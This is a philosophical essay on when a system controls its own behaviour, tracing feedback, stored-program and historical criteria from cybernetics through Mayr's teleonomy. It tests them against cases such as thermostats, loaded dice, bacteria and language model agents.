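# When does a system control its own behaviour? Philosophical criteria and their use in defining autonomous AI agents

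## Behaving, and controlling one's own behaviour

The philosophy of action is the study of the difference between what a system does and what merely happens to it. Philosophers usually begin with people, who know the difference from their own case, but the distinction also comes up for animals, machines and, lately, computer programs that work through long tasks with little supervision. A narrower question is which of the things a system does are under its own control.

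Your forearm might go up because a friend lifts it by the wrist, because a doctor taps the tendon at the crook of your elbow and makes it jerk, or because you wave to someone you know across the street. You might not be able to tell these movements apart from a photograph of the raised arm. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed roughly this puzzle when he asked what remains of my raising my arm if you take away the fact that my arm goes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats his question as the classic statement of the problem.

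In the first case the friend's muscles produce the movement, which could happen while you were asleep. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) report that the philosopher Fred Dretske counted a movement as part of a creature's behaviour when some event or process inside the creature is a salient part of the movement's cause. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, the arm moves but Bonnie has not behaved.

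The reflex falls just on the other side of that line, because your own nerves and muscles produce the jerk, even though the doctor's hammer sets it off. Wong gives a harder case in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), where a magnetic pulse applied to the head makes a hand rise. The person's own muscles contract here too, but the salient cause seems to be the experimenter's equipment, so the line is not perfectly sharp. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts coughs, sneezes and blinks in the same middle region, as things a person has "done" in some minimal sense while remaining passive. Colin McGinn remarks in *Action, Reaction, and Reflex* that philosophers of action typically set reflexes aside to get on to intentional action. This does little harm with people, but with machines it would exclude most of the interesting cases. "Behaviour" therefore needs its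 broad sense of whatever a system does, as opposed to what other things do to it, whether or not the system controls it.

The wave differs from the jerk in how you respond when something gets in the way. Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) lists the usual signs of a goal-directed movement: the agent compensates for obstacles, persists through at least some interference, and stops once she has reached the goal. If a heavy bag hangs from your wrist, you pull harder or wave with the other arm, and you lower the arm when your friend has seen you. You do none of this when your arm jerks. However, the nerve circuit behind such a jerk also helps to hold a muscle at a steady length, so a part of the body may control something that the person does not.

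Control is bringing something into a target state, or keeping it there, by acting on it. Self-control here means a system's control of its own behaviour, not the everyday sense of resisting temptation. This is closer to the usage in *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024), where the term refers to a special causal power that certain living things have over themselves.

Wong separates two problems that are easily confused: the problem of action (which parts of what a system does count as its own acts?) and the problem of agenthood (can the system act at all?). A person whose arm jerks is still an agent, even though the jerk is not their act. Philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of action because they assumed that healthy adult humans are agents, but nobody can assume the same of a bacterium or a chatbot.

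Whether a system controls its own behaviour matters because we hold agents, unlike the wind, responsible for what they do, and because some accounts of moral status (whether a thing's interests count for their own sake) depend on agency. Regulators now also need a way to identify "agentic AI systems", roughly those that pursue a goal over several steps with limited human direction, in order to write rules for them.

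### A thermostat and a timer

Control is easiest to see in a machine with few parts, such as a room's electric heater and its thermostat, which is set to 20 °C. The thermostat switches the heater on when the air at its sensor falls below 19.5 °C and off when the air rises above 20.5 °C.

Suppose the room starts at 17 °C. The reading is below 19.5 °C, so the thermostat turns the heater on. The air warms past 20 °C, and when it rises above 20.5 °C, the thermostat turns the heater off. The room then loses heat through its walls, and the temperature falls past 20 °C again. When it drops below 19.5 °C, the cycle starts over.

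The thermostat is the controller, the air temperature is the controlled quantity, and the target, or setpoint, is 20 °C. Feedback means using the measured result of past output to adjust the next output. Here, the sensor measures the temperature of the air the heater has warmed, and that measurement determines whether the heater runs next.

The one-degree gap between the switching points keeps the heater from turning on and off every few seconds. At exactly 20 °C, whether the heater is running depends on which threshold the temperature crossed last, so even this device carries a little information about its own past. Åström and Murray (2006) note in a draft textbook on feedback that a good thermostat turns the heater off a little early because heat takes time to spread.

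A timer could replace the thermostat and run the heater from six to nine in the morning and from five to ten at night. If the installer chose the hours well, the room may stay near 20 °C on an ordinary January day. But if someone leaves a window open and the room falls to 12 °C, the timer still switches at the same hours, and it still turns the heater on at five on a warm April afternoon. Engineers call this open-loop control because the controller does not use a measurement of the thing it is supposed to control. The thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and uses that measurement to keep the room near a target. Even in this case, accounts of control can disagree about whether the timer controls the temperature or only heats the room at certain hours.

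How much does the measurement buy? Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, works it out for a simplified car. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. An open-loop cruise control that aims at 65 mph fixes the throttle at 6.5 degrees, and on a 1% hill the car slows to 60. A closed-loop version reads the speedometer and sets the throttle, in degrees, to ten times the gap between the desired speed r and the actual speed y. With w for the slope in percent and u for the throttle angle:

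u = 10(r − y) and y = 10u − 5w, so y = (100r − 5w) / 101

The same hill now slows the car by 5/101 of a mile per hour, or about 0.05 mph instead of 5. On level road, however, the car settles at about 64.4 mph, because this controller opens the throttle only when there is a gap between the target speed and the actual speed, so a small gap must remain to keep the throttle open. Feedback makes a system much less sensitive to disturbances but does not guarantee that it hits its target exactly.

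*Extended Control Systems* (Gentry, 2020) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of control, under which A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever state, within B's normal range, A wants it to be in. Having a goal state is enough to count as "wanting" here, so A need not have human desires. By this definition, the thermostat controls the room's temperature only within limits. Its heater cannot cool the room on a hot day, and on a very cold night the walls may lose heat faster than the heater supplies it.

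The thermostat controls the temperature of a room, though, and whether it also controls its own behaviour depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. The thermostat alone acts on something outside itself, whereas the thermostat, heater and room together keep one of their own states steady. A person also chose the 20 °C. Gentry describes a similar chain of controllers in photography, where the photographer controls the autofocus, which controls the lens. An account of self-control has to say which link in such a chain counts as the system's own.

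### Three kinds of criterion

Suppose an inspector finds an unmarked box on a wall and has to decide whether it controls the temperature. She might watch what it does, open it, or ask how it came to be built that way.

A behavioural criterion depends only on what a system does and what it would do in other circumstances. Those other circumstances matter because a timer and a thermostat could leave the same record of switching on a day of steady weather, but only the thermostat would respond to an open window. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd's definition of control, which Gentry adapts, compares what the system does with what it would do across a large and well-chosen set of other circumstances. It also requires that the behaviour come about by the causal route that normally produces the system's successes, so it is not purely behavioural. Many proposals combine behavioural and non-behavioural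 conditions in this way.

An internal-structure criterion is based on how the system is built or organised inside. For the box on the wall, it might require a sensor, a stored target and a part that compares the sensor's reading with the target. The stored-plan criterion is of this kind. Under it, a system controls its behaviour if a plan or program held inside it directs what it does. The timer's schedule might count as such a plan, but a thermostat with a single setting has nothing that looks much like one.

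Under a historical criterion, whether a system controls its own behaviour depends on how its internal organisation came about, for example by learning or by design. Lockery and Stich give an example that shows why this history matters. You are at a friend's house on a warming day when the garage door opens. A metal strip in the thermostat bent in the heat and closed a circuit, which sent current to the door's motor. This explains what made the door open, but not why the thermostat is connected to the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the open door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody wired it that way as a joke. Two thermostats could be physically identical and still have been wired for different reasons, so neither watching them nor opening them would reveal those reasons.

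Wong uses two of these kinds, calling them "behavioural" and "architectural", and compares the first to a field biologist meeting an unknown species and the second to a physiologist. History is hard to assign to either kind, because some biological notions of structure already include how the structure arose.

Behavioural tests are prone to over-inclusion, admitting things they should exclude. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily attribute agency to flat geometric figures that appear to move, and Wong takes this as a warning about judging by appearances. Structural tests tend to exclude too much. If their requirements are based on the make-up of adult humans, such as language or a central nervous system, they rule out anything built differently, perhaps for no good reason, which Wong calls chauvinism.

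These are only tendencies. A behavioural test can also be chauvinistic. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, which is a poor test of agency for a crow. A structural test can also admit far too much. One objection, which may be called the simple-artefact objection, is that clocks, thermostats or loaded dice also meet the proposed criterion.

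### Nine test cases

We can charge a criterion with either failure only if we already have a view about some cases. Nearly everyone agrees that a falling stone does not control its own behaviour and that a healthy adult does, so getting those cases wrong counts heavily against a criterion. There is no such agreement about a bacterium or a piece of software, and a criterion that has done well on the easy cases might offer some guidance there. We can test every proposal against the same nine cases.

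| Case | What it does | What is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Drops when someone lets go of it | Solid rock |
| Loaded die | Lands on six more often than a fair die would | A weight near the face opposite the six |
| Clockwork music box | Plays one tune when someone winds it | A spring, and a cylinder whose pins fix the order of the notes |
| Thermostat | Switches a heater so that a room stays near 20 °C | A sensor, a target setting and a switch |
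| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Changes direction less often while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated | Receptors whose signals alter how it swims |
| Lookup-table machine | Gives a sensible answer to any typed question | A giant list that pairs every possible conversation, up to some length, with a ready-made reply |
| Person | Coughs, waves, makes plans and drops them | A nervous system shaped by growth and learning |
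| Chatbot answering once | Writes one reply to one message | A language model, trained to predict the next piece of text |
| Language model agent | Carries out a task, such as repairing a faulty program, over many steps | A language model, and a program that runs it repeatedly, feeds back results and lets it call tools |

Several of the cases are easiest to understand in pairs. The loaded die differs from an ordinary one only by a small weight, but because of that weight, part of the explanation for the sixes lies inside the die. The music box, like the timer, follows a fixed sequence and does not measure how the tune is going, so it contrasts well with the thermostat.

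The lookup-table machine is a thought experiment and could not be built. For messages of a hundred characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, its list would need 27^100 entries, or about 10^143, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The machine is useful for checking behavioural tests because it could type the same sentences as a person or a chatbot while only finding the right line in a list.

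The chatbot and the language model agent may contain the same model. After the chatbot replies, nothing happens until someone types again. In the agent, the surrounding program runs the code the model has written, puts the resulting error message into the model's next input, and runs the model again to get a correction. This is feedback in the same sense as the thermostat's, and much of the loop lies outside the model, as the room lies outside the thermostat. Anyone asking whether a language model agent controls its own behaviour must first say whether the agent is the model alone or the model together with the program that runs it.

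## 1943 to 1974: control by feedback and control by a stored program

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short essay the two men wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay made feedback, until then an engineering technique, a criterion of purpose, and it became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

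### Sorting behaviour from the outside

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object by its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it). They deliberately left out how the object works inside, so their criterion is behavioural. They called any change of an object with respect to its surroundings "behaviour". This sense is wider than the one used so far, since even a thrown stone behaves, and they narrowed it with a series of divisions. The second division separates two of their own examples, a target-seeking torpedo and a clock.

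The first division separates active from passive behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, even if it took in and stored that energy earlier. The thrown stone is passive because the thrower supplied the energy. A soaring bird is also passive, because it steers using energy that stays in the moving air. The torpedo and the clock are active because the torpedo carries its own fuel and the clock is driven by its own wound spring.

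Active behaviour is then either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship. The clock has no final condition, because its hands keep moving past every number. Its maker had a purpose in building it, but that does not make the clock's behaviour purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues treated a gun in the same way, since someone can use it to hit a target or fire it at random. They also pointed out that a roulette wheel's designer wants it to have no goal.

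A clock can contain feedback and still be unable to correct the time it shows. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, describes a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built in the third century BC. Water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a half-empty one, so Ktesibios held the level steady with a mechanism much like the float valve in a modern toilet tank. This mechanism controlled the water level, but the clock had no way to check the time, so if someone had started it an hour late, it would have stayed an hour behind.

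Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, and tried to anchor them in voluntary action. If you decide to drink from a glass of water, you choose to drink but don't choose the particular muscle contractions that bring the glass to your mouth. This is plausible for people, who can report what they chose, but it doesn't help much with a torpedo, which cannot.

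The third division separates purposeful behaviour with feedback from purposeful behaviour without it. The feedback has to be negative, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour in a way that reduces that distance. Positive feedback adds to whatever is already happening, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a growing howl. A target-seeking torpedo keeps receiving signals from the ship and corrects its course. A snake does not correct its strike at a frog, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles.

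Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to undermine this division by also writing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would leave nothing in the class without it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, suggests that they used "feedback" in two ways: a signal from the goal may only start the behaviour, or it may guide the behaviour throughout. The first sense covers the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. Neither sense covers another of their examples, a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light. The machine never receives a signal from the lamp, so the person who aims it has to locate the lamp, much as the person who sets a heating timer has to consider the weather.

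"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses the word "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour with feedback. Scientists distrusted teleology, or explanation by purposes, because it seemed to make a future event, such as a torpedo hitting a ship, cause the torpedo's earlier turns. With feedback, the present gap between the torpedo's course and the ship's position is enough to explain the next turn.

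The last division separates predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A bloodhound following a trail predicts nothing, because smell gives it information only about places. Rosenblueth and colleagues wondered whether humans differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

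This scheme gives sensible answers for the cases from the previous section. The falling stone is passive. Like the clock, the music box is active but has no goal. Like the amoeba, the thermostat with its heater and the bacterium swimming towards sugar are purposeful and guided by feedback, but not predictive.

The scheme also produced a medical hypothesis. A machine that chases a moving light and overcorrects will swing too far one way, then further the other way, and finally miss. Nahas recounts that Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people do this, and he at once named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. A patient with this damage looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth. The three men proposed that the cerebellum's main function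 is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The tremor is decent evidence that feedback helps people reach their goals, but it does not show that having a goal consists in feedback.

### Taylor's clock and the pursuing car

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that these definitions were far too broad. He noted that even a still object would count as behaving if other things moved around it. The term "correlation" was undefined, and he could only take it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. The literal definition would therefore count a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January as pursuing a goal, because it has reached a final condition that has a definite correlation in time with an event. It would also give a goal to a roulette wheel that someone has weighted so that it tends to stop at one number.

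Another problem was that a goal may not exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had pointed out in 1918 that you can hunt for a pin in a room with no pins in it. No signal can come from a pin that is not there, so a goal cannot always be an object in the surroundings.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. But according to Nahas, they also revised their classification so that passive objects could be purposeful too, and put the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel in this new class, thereby accepting one of the examples that Taylor had offered as absurd.

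Their best argument used the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They thought it made no important difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls steered it, because purpose should be "recognizable from the nature of the act" without any study of what is inside the car.

They are surely right about predicting the next few seconds. If the man jumps to the left, either car will turn left, so he should not wait to find out which kind it is. But the two cars behave alike only in a limited range of circumstances. If the human driver learns that she is chasing the wrong man, she will probably brake. The mechanical car will carry on unless somebody has given it a way to receive and respond to that information. In a rejoinder, Taylor held that purposive behaviour involves a desire for some result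 and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour will bring it about. The driver who brakes no longer believes that this is the man she wants. So the difference that mattered to Taylor can show up in behaviour, provided that the observer looks at enough different situations.

Taylor's argument about purpose in general is the stronger one. Once a weighted roulette wheel counts as purposeful, it is hard to see what the word excludes. The original rule about energy would have excluded the wheel, but it was not a good rule, because it also classed a soaring bird as passive even though the bird is presumably flying toward a goal.

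His clock does not refute the narrower claim about feedback, however. A torpedo knocked off course still heads for the ship. If someone oils the clock a week before New Year, it may stop on 3 January or not at all, because nothing was steering it towards midnight. The weighted wheel is a harder case for the claim. If someone turns it a little way from its resting place, gravity pulls it back, and from the outside this looks very much like correcting an error.

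Neither side said much about where a goal is when nothing in the surroundings matches it. A thermostat heats a 17 °C room to 20 °C and not to 25 °C, even though no part of the room need be at 20 °C beforehand. The obvious place to look for the explanation is the setting of the dial, but that means examining the thermostat's internal workings, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out not to do.

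### Plans and the hammered nail

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram proposed a theory of the internal processes that turn what an organism knows into what it does. Psychologists had long treated the reflex, in which a stimulus sets off a response, as the basic unit of behaviour. Miller, Galanter and Pribram thought the unit should be a feedback loop, and that many such loops, one inside another, could form a Plan.

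Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a Plan, which they capitalized, as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order in which the organism carries out a series of operations. "Hierarchical" means that larger steps contain smaller ones, as "make tea" contains "boil the water", which contains "fill the kettle". They thought that a Plan does for an organism essentially what a program does for a computer, and that readers could substitute "program" for "Plan" throughout their book. But they added that it was still only a hypothesis that Plans are nothing more than programs.

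Their basic loop is the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE. The system tests whether things are as they should be. If not, it operates on them and tests again. When the test succeeds, the system exits the loop and control passes to the next step. A thermostat runs a loop of this kind, testing the air temperature and operating the heater.

Their example with more than one level is a person hammering a nail. The outer test is whether the head of the nail is flush with the wood. Its operation is hammering, which is made up of two smaller loops, one for lifting the hammer and one for striking with it. Say that the head stands 12 mm above the wood, that each blow drives it in by 4 mm, and that the hammer starts in the lowered position:

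1. Test the nail. The head sticks up, so begin hammering.
2. Test the hammer. It is down, so lift it. Test it again. It is up, so leave the lifting loop.
3. Test the hammer. It is up, so strike. Test it again. It is down, so leave the striking loop.
4. Test the nail. The head still stands 8 mm above the wood, so go back to step 2.

After the third blow the head is flush and the person stops. The Plan does not specify the number of blows, so in harder wood, where each blow drives the nail only 3 mm, the same Plan produces four. In that wood, a plan that consisted only of the instruction "strike three times" would leave the head 3 mm above the surface, for the same reason that the heating timer fails when someone opens a window.

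The whole arrangement can in turn be one operation inside a larger Plan, such as putting up a shelf. If the telephone rings after the second blow, the rest of the hammering remains to be done, and Miller, Galanter and Pribram used the word "intention" for the unfinished parts of a Plan that someone has begun to carry out. (The philosopher Michael Bratman later built a rather different theory of intention around plans.)

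This deals with one of the problems Taylor raised. The person hammering needs only a test for whether the nail is flush, which they can have without receiving a signal from a flush nail that does not exist yet. The same applies to Perry's pin, since someone who can tell a pin from a splinter can look for a pin in a room that has none.

Watching somebody hammer is weak evidence that they have such a hierarchical Plan, which is a claim about internal structure. The person would lift and strike in the same order if they followed a flat list of three rules, with no smaller loops inside larger ones: stop if the nail is flush, lift if the nail sticks up and the hammer is down, and strike if the nail sticks up and the hammer is up. An observer who records only the hammer's movements cannot tell the two arrangements apart.

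### Mayr's programs

Biologists often say things like "a turtle goes ashore to lay her eggs". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wanted to keep the "to" without implying that the future eggs cause the turtle to go ashore. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he wrote that an animal's purposive behaviour, so far as it depends on its genetic code, is neither more nor less purposive than the responses of a programmed computer. He called such behaviour "teleonomic", a word the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had introduced in 1958 to avoid the associations of "teleological".

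Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis*, defined a process or behaviour as teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". He contrasted this with teleomatic processes, which reach an end simply because of natural laws. A stone that rolls downhill comes to rest at the bottom, and a hot iron bar cools until it is as warm as the room. Gravity and the laws of heat produce these end points, and nothing in the stone or the bar specifies them.

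Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards an end. He added that a program is material and exists before the process begins. These two conditions rule out backward causation, because the program that directs the turtle is already inside her when she leaves the water.

The definition is a fairly pure stored-plan criterion and does not depend on how the program originated. Mayr believed that natural selection had produced the turtle's program and engineers had produced the computer's, but he treated a program's origin as entirely separate from its operation. He also applied "teleonomic" to processes, not objects. On his view, a torpedo behaves teleonomically while it is chasing a ship but not while it is in storage.

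He disagreed with the cyberneticians about feedback, which he called only an "executive" mechanism. Feedback makes a process more accurate but does not start it or set its goal. With a thermostat, a person chooses the temperature and feedback achieves it. In an organism, he thought, the genetic program sets the goal.

The music box and the thermostat show how much of this is right. The music box has a program but no feedback. Its pins determine which tune it plays, but they can't correct errors. If you hold the cylinder still for five seconds, the tune resumes from the same note, five seconds late, and if a tooth of the metal comb snaps, that note is missing from then on. The thermostat has feedback but almost no program. Its feedback explains why the room warms up again after someone opens a window, but not why the target is 20 °C. The hammering Plan has both, so it sets the order of the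 blows and adjusts to the hardness of the wood.

Feedback and programs mostly explain different things, and it would be odd to call feedback a mere executive when it lets a thermostat cope with open windows. Feedback can also sometimes set the goal. The psychologist Edwin Holt, whose work Nahas describes, imagined in 1915 a simple swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side, each driving the fin on the opposite side. If the light is to the left, the right fin beats harder and the creature turns left, so it swims towards the light. No part of it stores a goal as the thermostat's dial does. The wiring of the loop fixes the goal, so if each spot drove the fin on its own side instead, the creature would swim away from the light.

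The comparison with computers also has a weakness, because a program does nothing until something runs it. A music box's cylinder likewise needs a spring to turn it and a comb for the pins to pluck. Nahas reports the historian Evelyn Fox Keller's objection that biologists who spoke of a genetic program treated genes as both controlling and controlled. If DNA only stores information that the rest of the cell uses, then the cell does much of the controlling. Defining a stored-plan criterion therefore requires deciding whether the plan controls the behaviour or the whole system does so by using the plan.

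A defender of the criterion could reply that the wiring of Holt's swimmer is also a program, because it is an arrangement already in place that leads the creature towards an end. The definition does seem to allow this, but then almost any device with a suitable shape or a well-placed weight also has a program. Mayr accepted this, and counted the weight in a loaded die and the mechanism that makes a clock strike the hour as simple programs.

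## The objection that simple artefacts are controlled by their structure too

Mayr chose the die and the clock as examples on purpose. Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, quotes the 1974 passage in which Mayr explained that he had deliberately chosen a definition of "program" that does not distinguish organisms from man-made machines. Alongside the die, he listed a "fixed" number wheel, much like the weighted wheel that Taylor had offered as an absurdity.

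Mayr could afford these examples because he was defining goal-directed processes and never claimed that a die controls itself. Someone who holds that direction from inside is enough for self-control can't afford them, because they lead to this argument:

1. If a structure inside a system directs the system's behaviour, the system controls its own behaviour.
2. Structures inside a loaded die, a clock and a music box direct what these things do.
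3. So a loaded die, a clock and a music box control their own behaviour.
4. But they do not.
5. So direction by an internal structure is not enough for self-control.

The argument is valid, so anyone who disagrees has to reject premise 2 or premise 4, or replace premise 1 with something more demanding. (Other objects can stand in for the die, such as the bottle cap that figures in later debates about internal search.)

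Mayr eventually gave up his version of premise 2. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he withdrew the loaded die example after criticism and wrote that human artefacts are only analogues of things with programs. This is not very convincing, because in the same article he treats the programs of computing and biology as strictly equivalent and says that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. If origin is irrelevant, the weight in the die cannot fail to be a program just because a cheat put it there. Vitale adds that Mayr took the idea of a program from computers, which are artefacts, and used it to define something he then denied to artefacts.

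### Why the die does not control itself

Premise 4 looks obvious, but the reason for it matters a good deal. One possible reason is that an artefact can never control itself, because somebody designed it to do what it does. Lynne Rudder Baker argued for something like this in 1981, and *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) sets out her reasoning in steps. A machine is something people have designed and programmed, so it works only by applying rules to discrete inputs. Nothing that works only this way is self-conscious. But an agent in its own right has to form intentions, and forming an intention means thinking "I shall do this", which requires self-consciousness. So no machine can be an agent in its own right.

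Baker's argument would exclude the die only by excluding every possible machine. Berkich replies that its standard is too high even for people. A caveman fleeing a tiger has no time to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it, yet he surely climbs it intentionally. Baker later allowed that infants and dogs have a simpler kind of agency, which requires a point of view but no concept of oneself. She also came to deny that artefacts are deficient merely because somebody made them for a purpose.

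Premise 4 does not depend on her argument. A pebble with a dense vein of ore along one side will also tend to land the same way up. Nobody designed the pebble, but it still controls its landing no more than the die does.

Reflexes in living bodies also raise a problem for premise 1, so the objection is not just a prejudice against machines. Mayr held that a program closes your eyelid when something comes towards your eye. The structure that directs the blink is inside you, but you do not control the blink the way you control a wink. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports a related complaint by the philosopher Ernest Nagel that the knee jerk is programmed but does not seem to have a goal. Mayr thought that the knee jerk might be only a by-product of how certain nerves work. Even if he was right, the blink remains a problem because it has an obvious use.

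### Control by degrees

One could still reject premise 4 and say that the die controls its behaviour, but only very slightly. This view is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose the weight raises the chance of a six from one in six to one in four. It then favours a single outcome and usually fails to produce it. A thermostat whose dial runs from 10 to 30 °C can hold a room near any of 21 whole-degree targets, and it can compensate for an open window. The music box is more reliable than the die, but it plays only one tune and cannot make up for a missed note.

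Ranking such things requires a measure, and Nagel's account of goal-directedness, as Okasha describes it, provides two that seem to come in degrees. Plasticity is the ability to reach a goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence is the ability to stay on course by adjusting internally to compensate for disturbances. The human body shows both when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%.

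A marble in a bowl comes close to passing the test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if pushed away. To exclude it, Nagel added a requirement called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, it requires that the disturbance and the correction could vary independently if a particular mechanism did not connect them. If you cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater, the room can get cold while the heater stays off. The marble has no comparable mechanism that could be removed to separate its position from the pull that brings it back.

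Like the marble, the die fails this test, which seems right. But a scale that starts with orthogonality and then counts targets and disturbances abandons premise 1. The music box ranks below the thermostat on this scale, despite having a much more elaborate internal structure. The scale may well be a good one, but it measures how well a system copes and does not settle how much coping amounts to self-control.

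### A plan apart from the mechanism

A stricter version of premise 1 would require a plan that is separate from the mechanism that carries it out. Mayr moved in this direction when he wrote that a program contains both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. The weight in a loaded die contains no instructions, but in a music box the pins on the cylinder fix the order of the notes, while the spring supplies the force and the comb makes the sound. With a different cylinder, the same spring and comb play a different tune.

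Being able to swap a part is not enough. If you drilled the weight out of the die and put it opposite the three, the same die would favour threes. The weight seems to differ from the pins because gravity turns the die by pulling on the weight, whereas the pins only determine where and when the spring's force acts. By this standard the die fails. The thermostat passes, but only to a small degree, since its dial holds a target and a separate heater does the heating.

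The music box also meets the requirement of separate encoding, and more clearly than the thermostat does, because its pinned cylinder is an especially clear example of a separately encoded plan. The requirement therefore excludes the most embarrassing example but does not refute the argument.

The objection also raises the question of what the plan has to be inside. Hennig (2011) points out in *Teleonomy* that the genetic code that regulates a bone's growth may be inside the organism and the bone, but is not in any clear sense inside the process of growth. Relative to that process, the code is an external condition, as gravity is for a falling stone. Hennig concludes that Mayr's distinction between programmed and merely law-governed processes is not clear.

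The stored-plan criterion can avoid this difficulty if it is applied to systems instead of processes, but then the result depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A fairground organ plays from a folded book of punched card that an attendant feeds into it. The organ contains a plan only if the book counts as part of it, although the music is the same either way.

### Conforming to a rule and consulting it

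In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between rules that fit a behaviour and rules that guide it. A rule fits a behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and guides it only if the rule is among the behaviour's causes. A planet's motion fits Kepler's laws, but nothing in the planet uses those laws to determine its path.

Quine noted that two sets of grammatical rules might pick out exactly the same English sentences as correct, so that anything a speaker said correctly would fit both. If she had learned only one set, only that set could guide her. The example of hammering a nail raised the same difficulty, because the person's movements fitted a nested Plan and a flat list of three rules equally well.

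Fitting a rule is certainly too weak a criterion. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that, on Mayr's view, a dropped stone is programmed to fall, since we can predict that it will. Mayr replied that, by Engels's reasoning, a stone that falls in the mountains and happens to kill someone was programmed to kill, which is absurd. He added that every lump of uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. In Quine's terms, the stone and the uranium fit rules that do not guide them.

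Quine held that a rule guides a person's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. This requirement excludes the die, the music box and the thermostat, but it also excludes most grammatical speech, since few speakers could state the rules.

If we weaken the criterion, so that a stored rule guides a system whenever some part responds to the rule and changing the rule would change the behaviour, the music box qualifies again. Moving one pin across by the width of a tooth changes one note of the tune. The pins cause each note the comb plays, so the comb does not merely happen to conform to them.

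A more promising intermediate version requires the system to apply its plan in the light of present conditions. A thermostat meets this requirement because it compares the temperature with its setting before it switches the heater, whereas a music box does not, because its cylinder keeps turning even if the comb has lost a tooth. This version seems to separate the two devices correctly, but it relies on the thermostat's sensor, so it brings back the feedback that Mayr called merely executive. It also implies that the thermostat controls its own behaviour, which some people will accept and others will regard as the same objection again.

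It is also hard in practice to tell whether a system consults a plan. Nagel complained that nobody can observe the program behind an organism's behaviour, although people judge quite reliably which behaviour has a goal. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. He is right, since a system can have a plan that nobody can observe. But Mayr granted that biologists infer the existence of programs from what organisms do, and behaviour that fits one rule will generally fit others. Anyone applying the criterion therefore needs to look inside the system, or at least to interfere with the stored rule and see what changes.

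### Revising the plan

None of the three devices can change its own plan. Somebody has to move the weight, replace the cylinder or turn the dial. Requiring a system to be able to revise its plan would therefore exclude all three, so this reply works better than the others on the cases that prompted the objection.

However, this requirement would probably exclude a lot of animal behaviour. Mayr distinguished closed programs, whose instructions are complete in the DNA, from open programs, which take in further information during an animal's life. A gosling has an open program for following its parent, and experience fills in which object counts as the parent. Closed programs seem to control most of the instinctive behaviour of insects. If self-control required an open program, much insect behaviour would not qualify, and presumably neither would that of the bacterium swimming towards sugar.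 Even the gosling revises its program only modestly, by filling in a blank.

Organisms do not automatically have an advantage here. Vitale quotes the biologist François Jacob, who noted that a computer can add or delete information in its program according to the results it gets, whereas experience cannot alter the sequence of an organism's DNA. Any such revision in an organism has to happen outside its DNA. Mayr allowed for this with his concept of somatic programs, such as the one in a turkey's nervous system that runs its courtship display. Genes direct the development of that program, which then works independently of them.

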